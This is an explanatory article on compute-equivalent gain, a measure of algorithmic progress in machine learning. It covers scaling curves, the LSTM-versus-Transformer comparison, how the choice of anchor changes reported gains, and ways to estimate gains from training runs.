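# Compute-equivalent gain and the baseline scaling curve it is measured against

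## What does it mean to say that an algorithm is worth a multiple of compute?

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures progress in the methods for training machine-learning models. It is the number of times more computation an older method would need to match the result of a newer one. If matching a 2023 language model with 2019 methods would take five times the computation used to train it, the newer methods have a gain of five. Researchers use the measure to compare very different improvements, such as a new network architecture and a cleaner dataset, on one scale, and to separate progress due to better methods from progress due to more computation.

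### Compute, loss and recipe

Training adjusts the parameters of a neural network, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that this takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule of thumb. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process one token (a word or a piece of one), and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. With N parameters and D tokens of training text, the total is

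C ≈ 6ND

so a model of 70 billion parameters that trains on 1.4 trillion tokens takes roughly 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The count ignores how fast the operations run. A quicker chip, or code that keeps the chip busier, shortens the training run and leaves C where it was.

Loss is the usual measure of performance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over text held out of training. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2.0, in natural logarithms, corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token.

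The recipe for a training run is everything about it except the compute budget: the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), the data, the settings, and the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses "algorithm" in this wide sense, so a new learning-rate schedule counts as a different algorithm, just as a new architecture does.

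### The scaling curve

When researchers train one recipe at larger and larger budgets, the loss falls in a regular way. Kaplan and colleagues found that it follows a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.050, provided the model has the best size for each budget. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, repeated the exercise on images, video and mathematics problems, where the loss levelled off towards a constant. They call the constant the irreducible loss, because it estimates the randomness in the data that no model could predict away. Subtracting it leaves the reducible loss R, and this is the part that follows the power law:

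R(C) = A · C^(−a)

A sets the height of the curve, and the scaling exponent a sets its steepness. Taking logarithms gives log R = log A − a log C, a straight line with slope −a.

For small modern Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues fitted A = 86.2 and a = 0.093, with an irreducible loss of 1.9. The fitted loss is 4.70 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 4.16 at 10¹⁷ FLOP. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by about 0.81, and halving it takes 2^(1/0.093), or roughly 1,700, times the compute. Curves this flat make compute multiples large. If a better method lowers the loss by a few percent, the older recipe may need several times the compute to match it.

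Researchers infer the irreducible loss by finding the constant that makes the curve fit best. Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful value for language.

### Why the curve has to be compute-optimal

Writing R as a function of C alone hides a choice, since the same budget can pay for a large model that reads little text or a small model that reads a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, define the optimal split as the pair N, D with the lowest loss among all pairs that cost C. They trained over 400 models to find it, and one of their fits is

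L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of data grows. With 6ND fixed, reducing one of these terms increases the other.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a large range of tests. The performance a model reaches with a given amount of compute therefore depends on how that compute is split between parameters and tokens, and the scaling curve uses the best split at every budget.

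A baseline curve that is not compute-optimal can inflate the measured gain, as the formula above shows. Gopher's model size and data give a reducible loss of about 0.30. Gopher used about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, but the best split between model size and data would reach the same loss with about 1.3 × 10²³. A new optimizer that halved the compute needed would, with that split, match Gopher with about 6.4 × 10²² FLOP. Measured against Gopher, this would be a gain of about eight, even though the optimizer contributed only a factor of two.

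The missing factor of four is real progress, but crediting it to the optimizer is a mistake. It comes from a better rule for splitting compute, which is also part of the recipe. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated that the gain from replacing Kaplan's rule with Hoffmann's was 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of Google's much larger PaLM.

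*More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) offers preliminary evidence that performance depends mostly on total compute, however it is split between model size and training data. It points to strong models such as Meta's Llama 3, which trained on some ten times more tokens than Hoffmann's rule recommends. The formula partly supports this, since a model trained on ten times the optimal amount of text for its size needs only about 1.4 times the compute of an optimal run with the same loss. Gopher needed more extra compute because it was further from the optimum in the other direction, with about one token per parameter compared with Chinchilla's twenty. An error of a factor of 1.4 is tolerable when the claimed gain is a factor of 20, but it is larger than a claimed gain of 1.2.

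### The gain as a horizontal distance

Given an older and a newer recipe, each with its scaling curve, the compute-equivalent gain is the compute the older one needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the compute the newer one needs to reach the same level:

G = C_old / C_new, at equal performance

In a plot of loss against compute, the compute axis is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. Both curves slope down to the right, and the newer one lies below and to the left of the older. A horizontal line at the chosen loss crosses the newer curve at C_new and, further right, the older curve at C_old. The distance between the crossings is log C_old − log C_new, which is log G.

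Suppose the older recipe's reducible loss follows R = 100 · C^(−0.1), where C is training compute in FLOP, and its irreducible loss is 1.70. At 10²⁰ FLOP, its reducible loss is 1.00 and its total loss is 2.70. A newer recipe reaches a total loss of 2.55 with the same compute. To match it, the older recipe would need a reducible loss of 0.85, which takes (100/0.85)¹⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about five times the compute the newer recipe used, so G is about 5. On the plot, the two curves cross the 2.55 loss level 0.7 of a tenfold step apart.

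If the newer curve has the same exponent and only a lower coefficient, setting the two reducible losses equal gives

G = (A_old / A_new)^(1/a)

and compute has dropped out. The curves are parallel on logarithmic axes and the gain is five everywhere. The newer recipe could then also have matched the older model's 2.70 on 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fifth of the budget. When the exponents differ the distance changes along the curves, and it starts to matter where one reads it.

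Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate the gain in four steps. The first is to measure the performance of a model trained optimally with compute C and without the improvement. The second is to measure the better performance of a model trained with the improvement on the same C. The third is to estimate C′, the compute at which an optimally trained model without the improvement would match that better performance. The gain is then C′/C. They add that the gain depends on the family of models, since different families have different scaling curves.

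People in industry call the same idea a "compute multiplier". In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei describes a multiplier of two as reaching a given coding score for $5 million instead of $10 million. His definition is looser than the one used here because he measures training in dollars and includes gains from better use of hardware, whereas a gain measured in FLOP excludes both prices and hardware.

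### Why researchers want a common unit

Improvements reported directly as accuracy or loss, rather than as a multiple of compute, don't combine into an overall measure of progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) explains why. Results come in accuracy, translation scores, chess-style Elo ratings and loss, and there is no way to convert between them. Even within one unit, gains of the same size can mean very different things. A five-point gain in accuracy from 89% to 94% removes a little under half of the errors, while one from 94.99% to 99.99% removes all but one in five hundred.

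An algorithm's worth in compute is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement on a given test. Davidson and colleagues estimate this for a technique that raised a model's score on a mathematics benchmark by about 8 points. On that benchmark, roughly 200 times more training compute had raised the score by 20 points. Assuming that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, 8 points correspond to 200^(8/20), or about eight times the compute. The same paper also compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which used about ten times as much compute and scored 15 points higher on another test. At that rate, 8 points would correspond to only about 3.4 times the compute.

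Finding C_old only requires knowing when two models perform equally well, so any rescaling of the performance measure that preserves the order of results leaves the gain unchanged. Loss, reducible loss and perplexity (the exponential of the loss) all give the same G, as long as the curves are the measured ones. However, the gain on a mathematics benchmark can differ greatly from the gain on general text.

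For the same reason, a compute-equivalent gain of five on one test does not make a model as useful as five times the compute would. Teaching a model to use a calculator raises its arithmetic scores and little else, as Davidson and colleagues point out, while extra training compute tends to help on nearly every task. Amodei similarly concedes that scaling curves in general are "a crude average that ignores a lot of details".

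### Where the measure came from

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, took the idea from classical computer science, where programmers compare sorting methods by the work each does to produce the same sorted list. They held performance fixed at the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and tracked how the compute needed to reach it fell. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, used compute itself as the scale of performance, under the name "intrinsic performance". Davidson and colleagues introduced the term compute-equivalent gain later that year, noted its resemblance to Hilton's definition, and applied the measure to techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as giving it a web browser. Gundlach and colleagues, in a 2025 paper revised in 2026, replaced the single number with a function of compute, so the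 multiple that one recipe is worth relative to another can change with scale.

Intrinsic performance uses the baseline curve itself as the scale for measuring performance. Hilton and colleagues needed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and there is generally no loss of the kind language models have. One of their examples is StarPilot, a shooting game that gives one point per enemy destroyed and a bonus of ten for reaching the end of the level. A mean score of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but reaching 15 or 20 takes little more. The score therefore rises unevenly with compute, and no simple power law fits it.

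Intrinsic performance measures a player by the compute needed to reach its score, rather than by the score itself. It is defined relative to a family of models that differ in size but are trained in the same way. A player's intrinsic performance is the least compute with which a model of any size in that family reaches the same average score. The most efficient models in the family have an intrinsic performance equal to the compute they used, and the others have an intrinsic performance lower than the compute they used. If a newer recipe produces a player with compute C_new, and that player's intrinsic performance in the older family is C_old, then the gain is G = C_old / C_new.

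*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that intrinsic performance helps to decide how to allocate a budget but, by construction, does not predict how well the resulting agent will play. The paper instead uses a form of Elo rating, which rose steadily with the logarithm of compute and allowed extrapolation over as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. A compute-equivalent gain does not predict scores either. If a recipe is worth five times the compute, the scaling curve is still needed to find how much that improves performance. In the toy case above, it lowers the loss from 2.70 to 2.55.

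## Does it matter whether performance or compute is held fixed?

When two recipes have different scaling exponents, two researchers can compare them at the same budget and correctly report different gains, such as 14 and 37. One researcher calculates how much compute the older recipe needs to match the newer run, while the other calculates how little the newer recipe needs to match the older run.

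### Three anchors

Every compute-equivalent gain is a ratio of two compute budgets that reach the same performance, but researchers choose that performance in three different ways. Below, C_old(L) is the compute the older recipe needs to reach loss L, and C_new(L) is the compute the newer one needs.

The most direct choice is a threshold, a loss or score fixed in advance. Both recipes train until they reach it, and the gain is

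G(L) = C_old(L) / C_new(L)

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines the gain at fixed performance, as Hernandez and Brown did when they used AlexNet's accuracy. Amodei's "compute multiplier" also holds performance fixed. In the passage that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes, a multiplier of two halves the cost of scoring 40% on a coding task and also halves the cost of scoring 60%, so the example assumes that the gain doesn't change with scale.

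A researcher can also start from a run of the newer recipe. It used compute C and reached a loss L_new(C), and the question is how much compute the older recipe would need to reach that loss:

G_newer(C) = C_old(L_new(C)) / C

This is Davidson and colleagues' four-step definition. Papers that propose new optimizers also use it under other names. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) takes the loss a new optimizer reaches at each of several compute budgets, finds the compute at which the baseline optimizer would reach the same loss, and calls the ratio a compute multiplier. *SNOO* (2025) uses a fitted power law to calculate the same ratio for a different optimizer, and calls it a compute factor.

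The remaining choice is to start from a run of the older recipe, with compute C and loss L_old(C), and ask how little the newer recipe needs to match it:

G_older(C) = C / C_new(L_old(C))

Gundlach and colleagues use this version in their formal definition. They look for a function f such that the newer recipe, trained with compute C/f(C), performs as well as the older recipe trained with C.

Davidson and colleagues also mention this version. They call it "an equally valid alternative definition" and warn that it gives a different value from theirs if the gain varies with scale. They had reason to expect such variation, since chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through a problem step by step, typically helps larger models more. They didn't quantify the difference between the two values. They calculated each gain at the scale used in the paper that introduced the technique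 and avoided extrapolating it to larger models.

Many of their estimates are lower bounds, and one pair of runs can give a lower bound under both definitions. In one technique they reviewed, a language model writes 100 solutions to a mathematical word problem and a fine-tuned copy picks the most promising one. A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 using this technique outperformed a 175-billion-parameter version without it, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Matching the small model's performance with the older method would therefore take more than 26 times the small model's compute, so G_newer is above 26 at the small model's budget. Matching the large model's performance with the newer method would take less than a 26th of the large model's compute, so G_older is above 26 at the large model's budget.

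### From a gap in loss to a ratio of compute

Suppose that both recipes train with the same compute C and reach reducible losses R_old and R_new, with R_new the lower. The ratio R_old/R_new describes how much better the newer recipe did, but in units of loss. To turn it into a ratio of compute, one has to move along one of the two scaling curves until the losses match, and the answer depends on which curve one moves along. Let the curves be

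R_old(C) = A_old · C^(−a)  and  R_new(C) = A_new · C^(−b)

To match the newer run, the older recipe has to bring its loss down from R_old to R_new. Multiplying its compute by G multiplies its reducible loss by G^(−a). Setting R_old · G^(−a) equal to R_new gives

G_newer = (R_old / R_new)^(1/a)

To match the older run, the newer recipe can give up compute until its loss has risen from R_new to R_old. Dividing its compute by G multiplies its reducible loss by G^b. Setting R_new · G^b equal to R_old gives

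G_older = (R_old / R_new)^(1/b)

The loss ratio is the same in both formulas, but the baseline's exponent converts it in one and the newer recipe's exponent in the other. If the older recipe's reducible loss is 10% higher, a baseline exponent of 0.05 makes G_newer equal to 1.1^20, or 6.7. With an exponent of 0.10 for the newer recipe, G_older is 1.1^10, or 2.6. Eliminating the loss ratio leaves

G_newer = G_older^(b/a)

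The two gains are equal if the exponents are equal, and both are one if the recipes perform equally well at C. If the newer recipe performs better at C, G_newer is larger than G_older when the newer recipe has the steeper curve, and smaller when it has the flatter one.

They always agree on which recipe is better at the budget C, because both exceed one exactly when R_old exceeds R_new. A gain read at a threshold can contradict them. If both exceed one at C, but the two curves cross and the threshold lies on the far side of the crossing, the gain at the threshold is below one.

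The same conversion applies to other measures of performance, as long as performance is linear in the logarithm of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into a single capability number for each model, and assumes that this number rises by a constant k for every unit of log compute. A better recipe raises the whole line. Dividing the rise by k gives the logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain, so the same rise implies a much larger gain when k is small. The paper estimates k separately for several model families, including 0.12 for Llama 3.1 and 0.20 for Llama 2. A capability rise of 0.3 is equivalent to using e^(0.3/0.12), or about 12 times, the compute with the Llama 3.1 slope, but only e^(0.3/0.20), or about 4.5 times, with the Llama 2 slope.

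The paper's main analysis assumes that progress raises the line without changing its slope. It adds that if the slope also changed, the compute saved could depend on the level of capability. One could then describe progress by the capability gained at a fixed compute budget, but converting that gain into compute still requires choosing between the old slope and the new one.

This holds even if the scaling curve isn't an exact power law. If the curve bends on logarithmic axes, its average slope between the two budgets replaces the exponent.

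### Measuring the LSTM and Transformer curves

Before the Transformer was introduced in 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, whereas a Transformer can directly access any earlier token in its window. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of small sizes to test whether the gain from switching to Transformers depends on compute.

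Gundlach and colleagues varied the width of the networks, producing Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million. All the models were trained on C4, a large collection of cleaned web text, with the same tokenizer and optimizer and sequences of 128 tokens. The Transformer had the now-standard components. The LSTM followed a strong recipe from 2017, with a single layer because two layers did worse at every size. The recipe also included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but they left it out after a test in which it raised the best loss from 5.9 to 6.5.

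Each model had a budget of 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. Running past that point doesn't distort the scaling curve, because the curve includes only the lowest loss at each level of compute.

A badly chosen learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could have put one architecture at a disadvantage. So for each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, using 5% of the normal training text. They fitted a parabola to the losses and took the learning rate at its lowest point. They then fitted a power law to these optimal values and used it to set the learning rate for every model size.

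They set the irreducible loss to 1.9 for both architectures, on the grounds that it is a property of the text and should not depend on the model. When they let a fitting program choose the constant within a range of 1.3 to 2.2, it came out close to 1.9 for each. After subtracting it, they fitted a power law to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards:

LSTM: R = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Transformer: R = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

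The LSTM's curve is the flatter one. Halving its reducible loss takes about 31,000 times the compute, against 1,700 times for the Transformer.

The 95% intervals on the exponents are at most ±0.001, but they cover little besides fitting error. Gundlach and colleagues expect more error from tuning, the irreducible loss and the choice of data. They also acknowledge that an exhaustive search over settings at every size might find an LSTM that scales better. The difference between the exponents is large compared with the fitting error, but it was measured on small models tuned in one way.

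### Both readings at 10¹⁷ FLOP

By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that budget the fits give a reducible loss of 2.88 for the LSTM and 2.26 for the Transformer, or total losses of 4.78 and 4.16. The ratio of the reducible losses is 1.274, so

G_newer = 1.274^(1/0.067) ≈ 37

G_older = 1.274^(1/0.093) ≈ 14

The LSTM would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match the Transformer, while the Transformer would need about 7.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to match the LSTM.

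Both numbers are correct horizontal distances between the same two curves, measured at different losses. The curves are a factor of 14 apart at a total loss of 4.78 and a factor of 37 apart at 4.16, because they spread as the loss falls. Gundlach and colleagues report a gap of a factor of 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at 2.5. The rounded coefficients they publish give about 7 and 25. All values in the table come from those rounded coefficients.

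| Where the gain is read | Reducible loss | LSTM compute (FLOP) | Transformer compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 3.40 | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| Older run, 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2.88 | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 7.4 × 10¹⁵ | 14 |
| Threshold | 2.50 | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 25 |
| Newer run, 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2.26 | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 37 |

Rounding explains the mismatch with the published gaps. An LSTM exponent of 0.0667, which rounds to 0.067, would give about 8 and 30 at the two thresholds. It would also raise the gains at 10¹⁷ FLOP from 14 and 37 to about 15 and 45. A change in the exponent's fourth decimal place moves the larger gain by about a fifth, so these gains are precise to one significant digit at most. With either exponent, the choice of anchor still changes the result nearly threefold.

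The two anchors also require different experiments. Measuring G_newer directly at 10¹⁷ FLOP would require training an LSTM with 37 times that compute, while measuring G_older only requires training a smaller Transformer, which takes little compute. Every row in the table extrapolates at least one curve beyond its fitted range, downwards for the Transformer or upwards for the LSTM. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 or 2023 requires extrapolating much further upwards.

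The choice makes little difference for most of the other improvements in the same study. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" Transformer, with four components reverted to roughly their 2017 versions. Its exponent was 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern one. The ratio of the exponents is 1.045, so a gain of 1.33 with the older run as the anchor would be 1.35 with the newer run.

### A function and its values

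Gundlach and colleagues distinguish the CEG function, which is f itself, from a CEG multiplier, which is the value of f at one point. The function compares two recipes at every budget where a match exists, while a multiplier compares one of the recipes with a particular model. If f is constant, a single test at any threshold that both recipes reach is enough to find it.

In their notation, f takes the older recipe's compute as its input. For the LSTM and the Transformer, f(10¹⁷) is about 14. The other figure, about 37, is f(3.7 × 10¹⁸), because a Transformer trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP matches an LSTM trained with 3.7 × 10¹⁸. A statement such as "the gain at 10¹⁷ FLOP" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which recipe used the 10¹⁷.

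Published summaries often don't say which recipe's compute they mean. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, for example, gives the gain of the Transformer over the LSTM as 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶, and Forethought gives about 6 at 10¹⁵ and 28 at around 10¹⁷, both without naming the recipe. Epoch AI's budgets are close to what the Transformer needs to reach the loss thresholds of 3.4 and 2.5 in the table, which suggests that they belong to the newer recipe. An LSTM needs about 8.5 × 10¹⁵ and 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the same losses. The gains in both articles differ slightly from the current ones because they come from an earlier version of the study. Gundlach and colleagues have since revised their numbers, including the total for all the improvements they account for, which fell from 6,930 in the 2026 ICML abstract to 3,360.

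The anchor also affects how fast the gain appears to grow. Substituting the power laws into the two formulas shows that G_older is proportional to C^(1 − a/b) and G_newer to C^(b/a − 1). For the LSTM and the Transformer, the exponents are 0.28 and 0.39. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gain therefore grows 1.9-fold if C is the older run's budget and 2.4-fold if it is the newer run's. A growth rate estimated from a series of increasingly large models is ambiguous unless it is clear which budget was used.

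Such growth doesn't require any new ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers a hypothetical in which the field switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute until 2025. If the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale, the multiplier rises tenfold over those seven years because the same function f is evaluated at a different point.

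*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states the assumption behind using a single multiplier, which amounts to writing capability as A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Under this rule, the gain from improving the algorithms from A_old to A_new is A_new/A_old, whether performance or compute is held fixed. The paper contrasts this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T, so capability cannot exceed T² if compute is frozen. One rule with both properties is T × min(A, T).

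With A_old = 10 and A_new = 100 under that second rule, the older algorithm reaches a capability of 10,000 at T = 1,000 and the newer one reaches 100,000, and the gain is ten under either definition. At T = 50 they reach 500 and 2,500. The older algorithm would need T = 250 to match the newer one, a gain of five, while the newer one would need T of about 22 to match the older, a gain of 2.2. The two definitions disagree between T = 10 and T = 1,000. They agree from T = 1,000 upwards because the smaller run with which the newer algorithm matches the older one then has a T of at least 100, which is enough for the newer algorithm to have its full effect.

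### What an old method would have cost, and what a new one saves

Anchoring at the newer run measures how many times as much compute the older methods would need to match that run's result. This is the right gain to use for dividing a model's improvement between compute and algorithms, and for calculating "effective compute", which Epoch AI defines as the gain multiplied by the training compute. The product is meant to be the compute that would have produced the same model with the older methods. For the 10¹⁷ FLOP Transformer, this is 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, using the gain of 37 measured at that run. The gain of 14 measured at the older run would give only 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and an LSTM trained with that much compute would have a total loss of 4.32, which is worse than the Transformer's 4.16.

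Anchoring at the older run gives the saving for someone who only wants the old result. The opposite mistake would be to divide 10¹⁷ FLOP by 37 and conclude that a Transformer could match the LSTM with 2.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Its total loss at that budget would be 5.07, well above the LSTM's 4.78. A paper's wording doesn't always show which definition it uses. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports its multiplier as compute saved but anchors it at the run with the new optimizer. The saving is relative to the compute the old optimizer would have needed to reach the new result, and someone who only wants the old result may save a different fraction.

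The difference can matter in practice when training compute is capped. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. According to the agreement's text, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. How soon an existing capability that now takes more compute will fit under the cap depends on the saving at that capability, so the anchor should be the older run or a threshold. For estimating how capable a model trained at the cap could become, the anchor should be the newer run. If gains grow with scale, a figure taken from the newest and largest runs will overstate how quickly the compute needed for older capabilities falls.

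Sometimes only one of the two gains is defined. If the older recipe's performance levels off below that of the newer run, no amount of compute would let the older recipe match it, so G_newer is undefined. G_older can still be defined, because the newer recipe may reach the older run's performance with less compute. Davidson and colleagues encountered this problem with software that lets a language model run code, store notes or browse the web. They argue that the gain means little for tasks that no model could do without such tools, and suggest comparing one such system with another.

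Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, fails in the other direction. One of Epoch AI's examples is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with about 3% of the compute. With BERT as the anchor, that is a gain of roughly 30, ignoring the 3% loss in performance and the compute used to train BERT itself. But if the largest model so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce it with less compute but offers no way to train a better model with 10²⁵ FLOP, since there is no stronger model to learn from. The gain is therefore large when measured at the older model's performance, but about one for a new run at 10²⁵ FLOP.

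## How is the gain estimated from actual training runs?

A scaling curve gives the best loss a recipe can reach at each compute budget, but researchers can train at only a few budgets. They estimate the gain from those runs by training both recipes to the same loss, comparing published models of different sizes, fitting a curve to the older recipe alone, or fitting curves to both. Other evidence comes from regressions on historical models and from the records of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model quickly, but both sources have their own problems.

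### Training both recipes to the same loss

The most direct method compares two training runs without fitting a curve. A researcher trains a model with the older recipe, picks a loss that it reaches, trains another model with the newer recipe and everything else unchanged, and records how much compute each run used to first reach that loss. If a training step uses the same compute under both recipes, the gain is the older recipe's number of steps divided by the newer recipe's.

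Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated the gain using nanoGPT, a small open-source version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained a compact model of about 50 million parameters and a full model of about 110 million for 50,000 steps each on OpenWebText, a collection of web text. Training the full model to convergence takes about 600,000 steps. The threshold was the unmodified model's loss at step 50,000. They then retrained each model with a change to the recipe and looked for the step at which it first reached that loss. A variant that reached it at step 25,000 would have a gain of two.

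Some variants never reached the threshold, so Sanderson and colleagues used each one's own lowest loss as its threshold and looked up when the unmodified model had passed that loss. Gains in the same column of their results can therefore be measured at different losses.

They expected three of the changes to help at any scale: layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network; rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode word order by rotating vectors; and FlashAttention, which reorganizes the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data. They expected two others, multi-query attention and sparse attention, to help mainly in larger models. In multi-query attention, parallel parts of the attention mechanism share some of their stored information. In sparse attention, the calculation for each token uses only some of the earlier tokens.

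| Change | Compact model: lowest loss | Compact model: gain | Full model: lowest loss | Full model: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.799 | 1.00 | 3.542 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 3.725 | 1.84 | 3.498 | 1.42 |
| RoPE | 3.725 | 1.87 | 3.398 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 3.794 | 1.06 | 3.532 | 1.00 |
| All three above | 3.656 | 3.48 | 3.287 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 3.846 | 0.67 | 3.535 | 0.93 |
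| Sparse attention | 3.886 | 0.52 | 3.418 | 0.96 |

The headline result, a combined gain of up to 3.5, is for the compact model, and the full model's gain was about half as large. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a newsletter article by one of the experimenters, reports the 3.5 for a model of about 165 million parameters, which matches neither size in the paper. Josephson also cautions that the experiment measured loss in pretraining (the main training run on general text), not the abilities of a finished model.

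The full model's gains for multi-query attention and sparse attention contradict its losses. Both changes ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, so both reached the threshold within 50,000 steps and should have gains of at least one, but the published gains are 0.93 and 0.96. Sparse attention also ended with a much lower loss than layer normalization, which has a gain of 1.42. It isn't clear whether the losses or the gains are wrong. The discrepancy matters because Sanderson and colleagues use these two gains as evidence that the gain from such changes approaches one as models grow.

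Another weakness is that a single crossing measures the distance between two curves at only one loss value. The rows for layer normalization and RoPE are an example. In the full model, layer normalization reached the threshold slightly sooner, but RoPE finished with a loss 0.1 lower, so RoPE would have had the larger gain at a lower threshold.

### Why a loss read midway through a run misleads

Most training recipes begin with a high learning rate and lower it towards the end. The large early steps make fast progress, but they keep the parameters jumping around the low point they are approaching, which keeps the loss high. When the steps shrink, the parameters settle and the loss drops quickly. A model halfway through a long run therefore has a higher loss than a model trained with the same compute on a schedule that ended at that point. The scaling curve should include only models that have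 finished their schedules.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes this problem in a comparison of learning rates for the open language model OLMo 2, at 7 billion parameters. Higher rates gave a lower loss early on, but lower rates overtook them later. The developers then took four variants after 300 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero over another 50 billion. The results differed little. Converting the earlier gaps between the curves into compute would have given a gain that mostly vanished once the runs finished properly. Comparisons of optimizers can mislead in the same way. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), which compares 11 optimizers, the ranking often changed during training.

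Some evidence suggests the problem is manageable. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. For these models, lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduced the loss by a nearly constant 2.45% and left the best settings largely unchanged, so the researchers fitted their scaling curves without that final phase. If the same percentage applies to both recipes in a comparison, two models with equal losses before the final phase will still have equal losses after it, and the estimated gain doesn't change.

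Comparing a finished run with an unfinished one causes a much larger error. Suppose the 2.45% also applied to the modern Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, its total loss would fall from 4.16 to 4.06. Its scaling curve implies that the same drop would otherwise take about 1.6 times as much compute, so the comparison could show an apparent gain of about 1.6 between two identical recipes.

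Threshold crossing understates the gain if the learning-rate schedule ends when the baseline run does. The baseline gets the full benefit of the final drop in learning rate, while the newer recipe has to reach the same loss partway through its run, with its learning rate still high. Sanderson and colleagues don't describe their schedule, so the size of the bias in their results is unknown.

The cleanest remedy is to do a separate run for every budget, each with a learning-rate schedule that ends when the run reaches its budget. An alternative that uses less compute is to train once at a constant learning rate, save copies of the model along the way, and give each copy a short cooldown. The final learning rate should also be the same for both recipes. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), lowering it to zero instead of to 10% of its peak improved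 the loss but reduced the average benchmark score from 46.26 to 45.88.

### Pairs of published models

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own. They looked for cases where a smaller model with an improvement outperformed a larger model that lacked it and had used more training compute. Where possible, they compared models with the same architecture and training method. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain.

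One example is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned (trained further on a small specialized dataset) to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Toolformer about 1.5 × 10²², so the gain on those tests is above 20. On question answering, a comparison with another model, OPT, gives a gain above 7. Translation did not improve significantly.

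The bound holds only if the larger model shows what the older method can do with that much compute. Toolformer is based on GPT-J, which is from a different model family than GPT-3, and Davidson and colleagues flag this as a source of error. Some of Toolformer's advantage may come from GPT-J's original training rather than from the tools.

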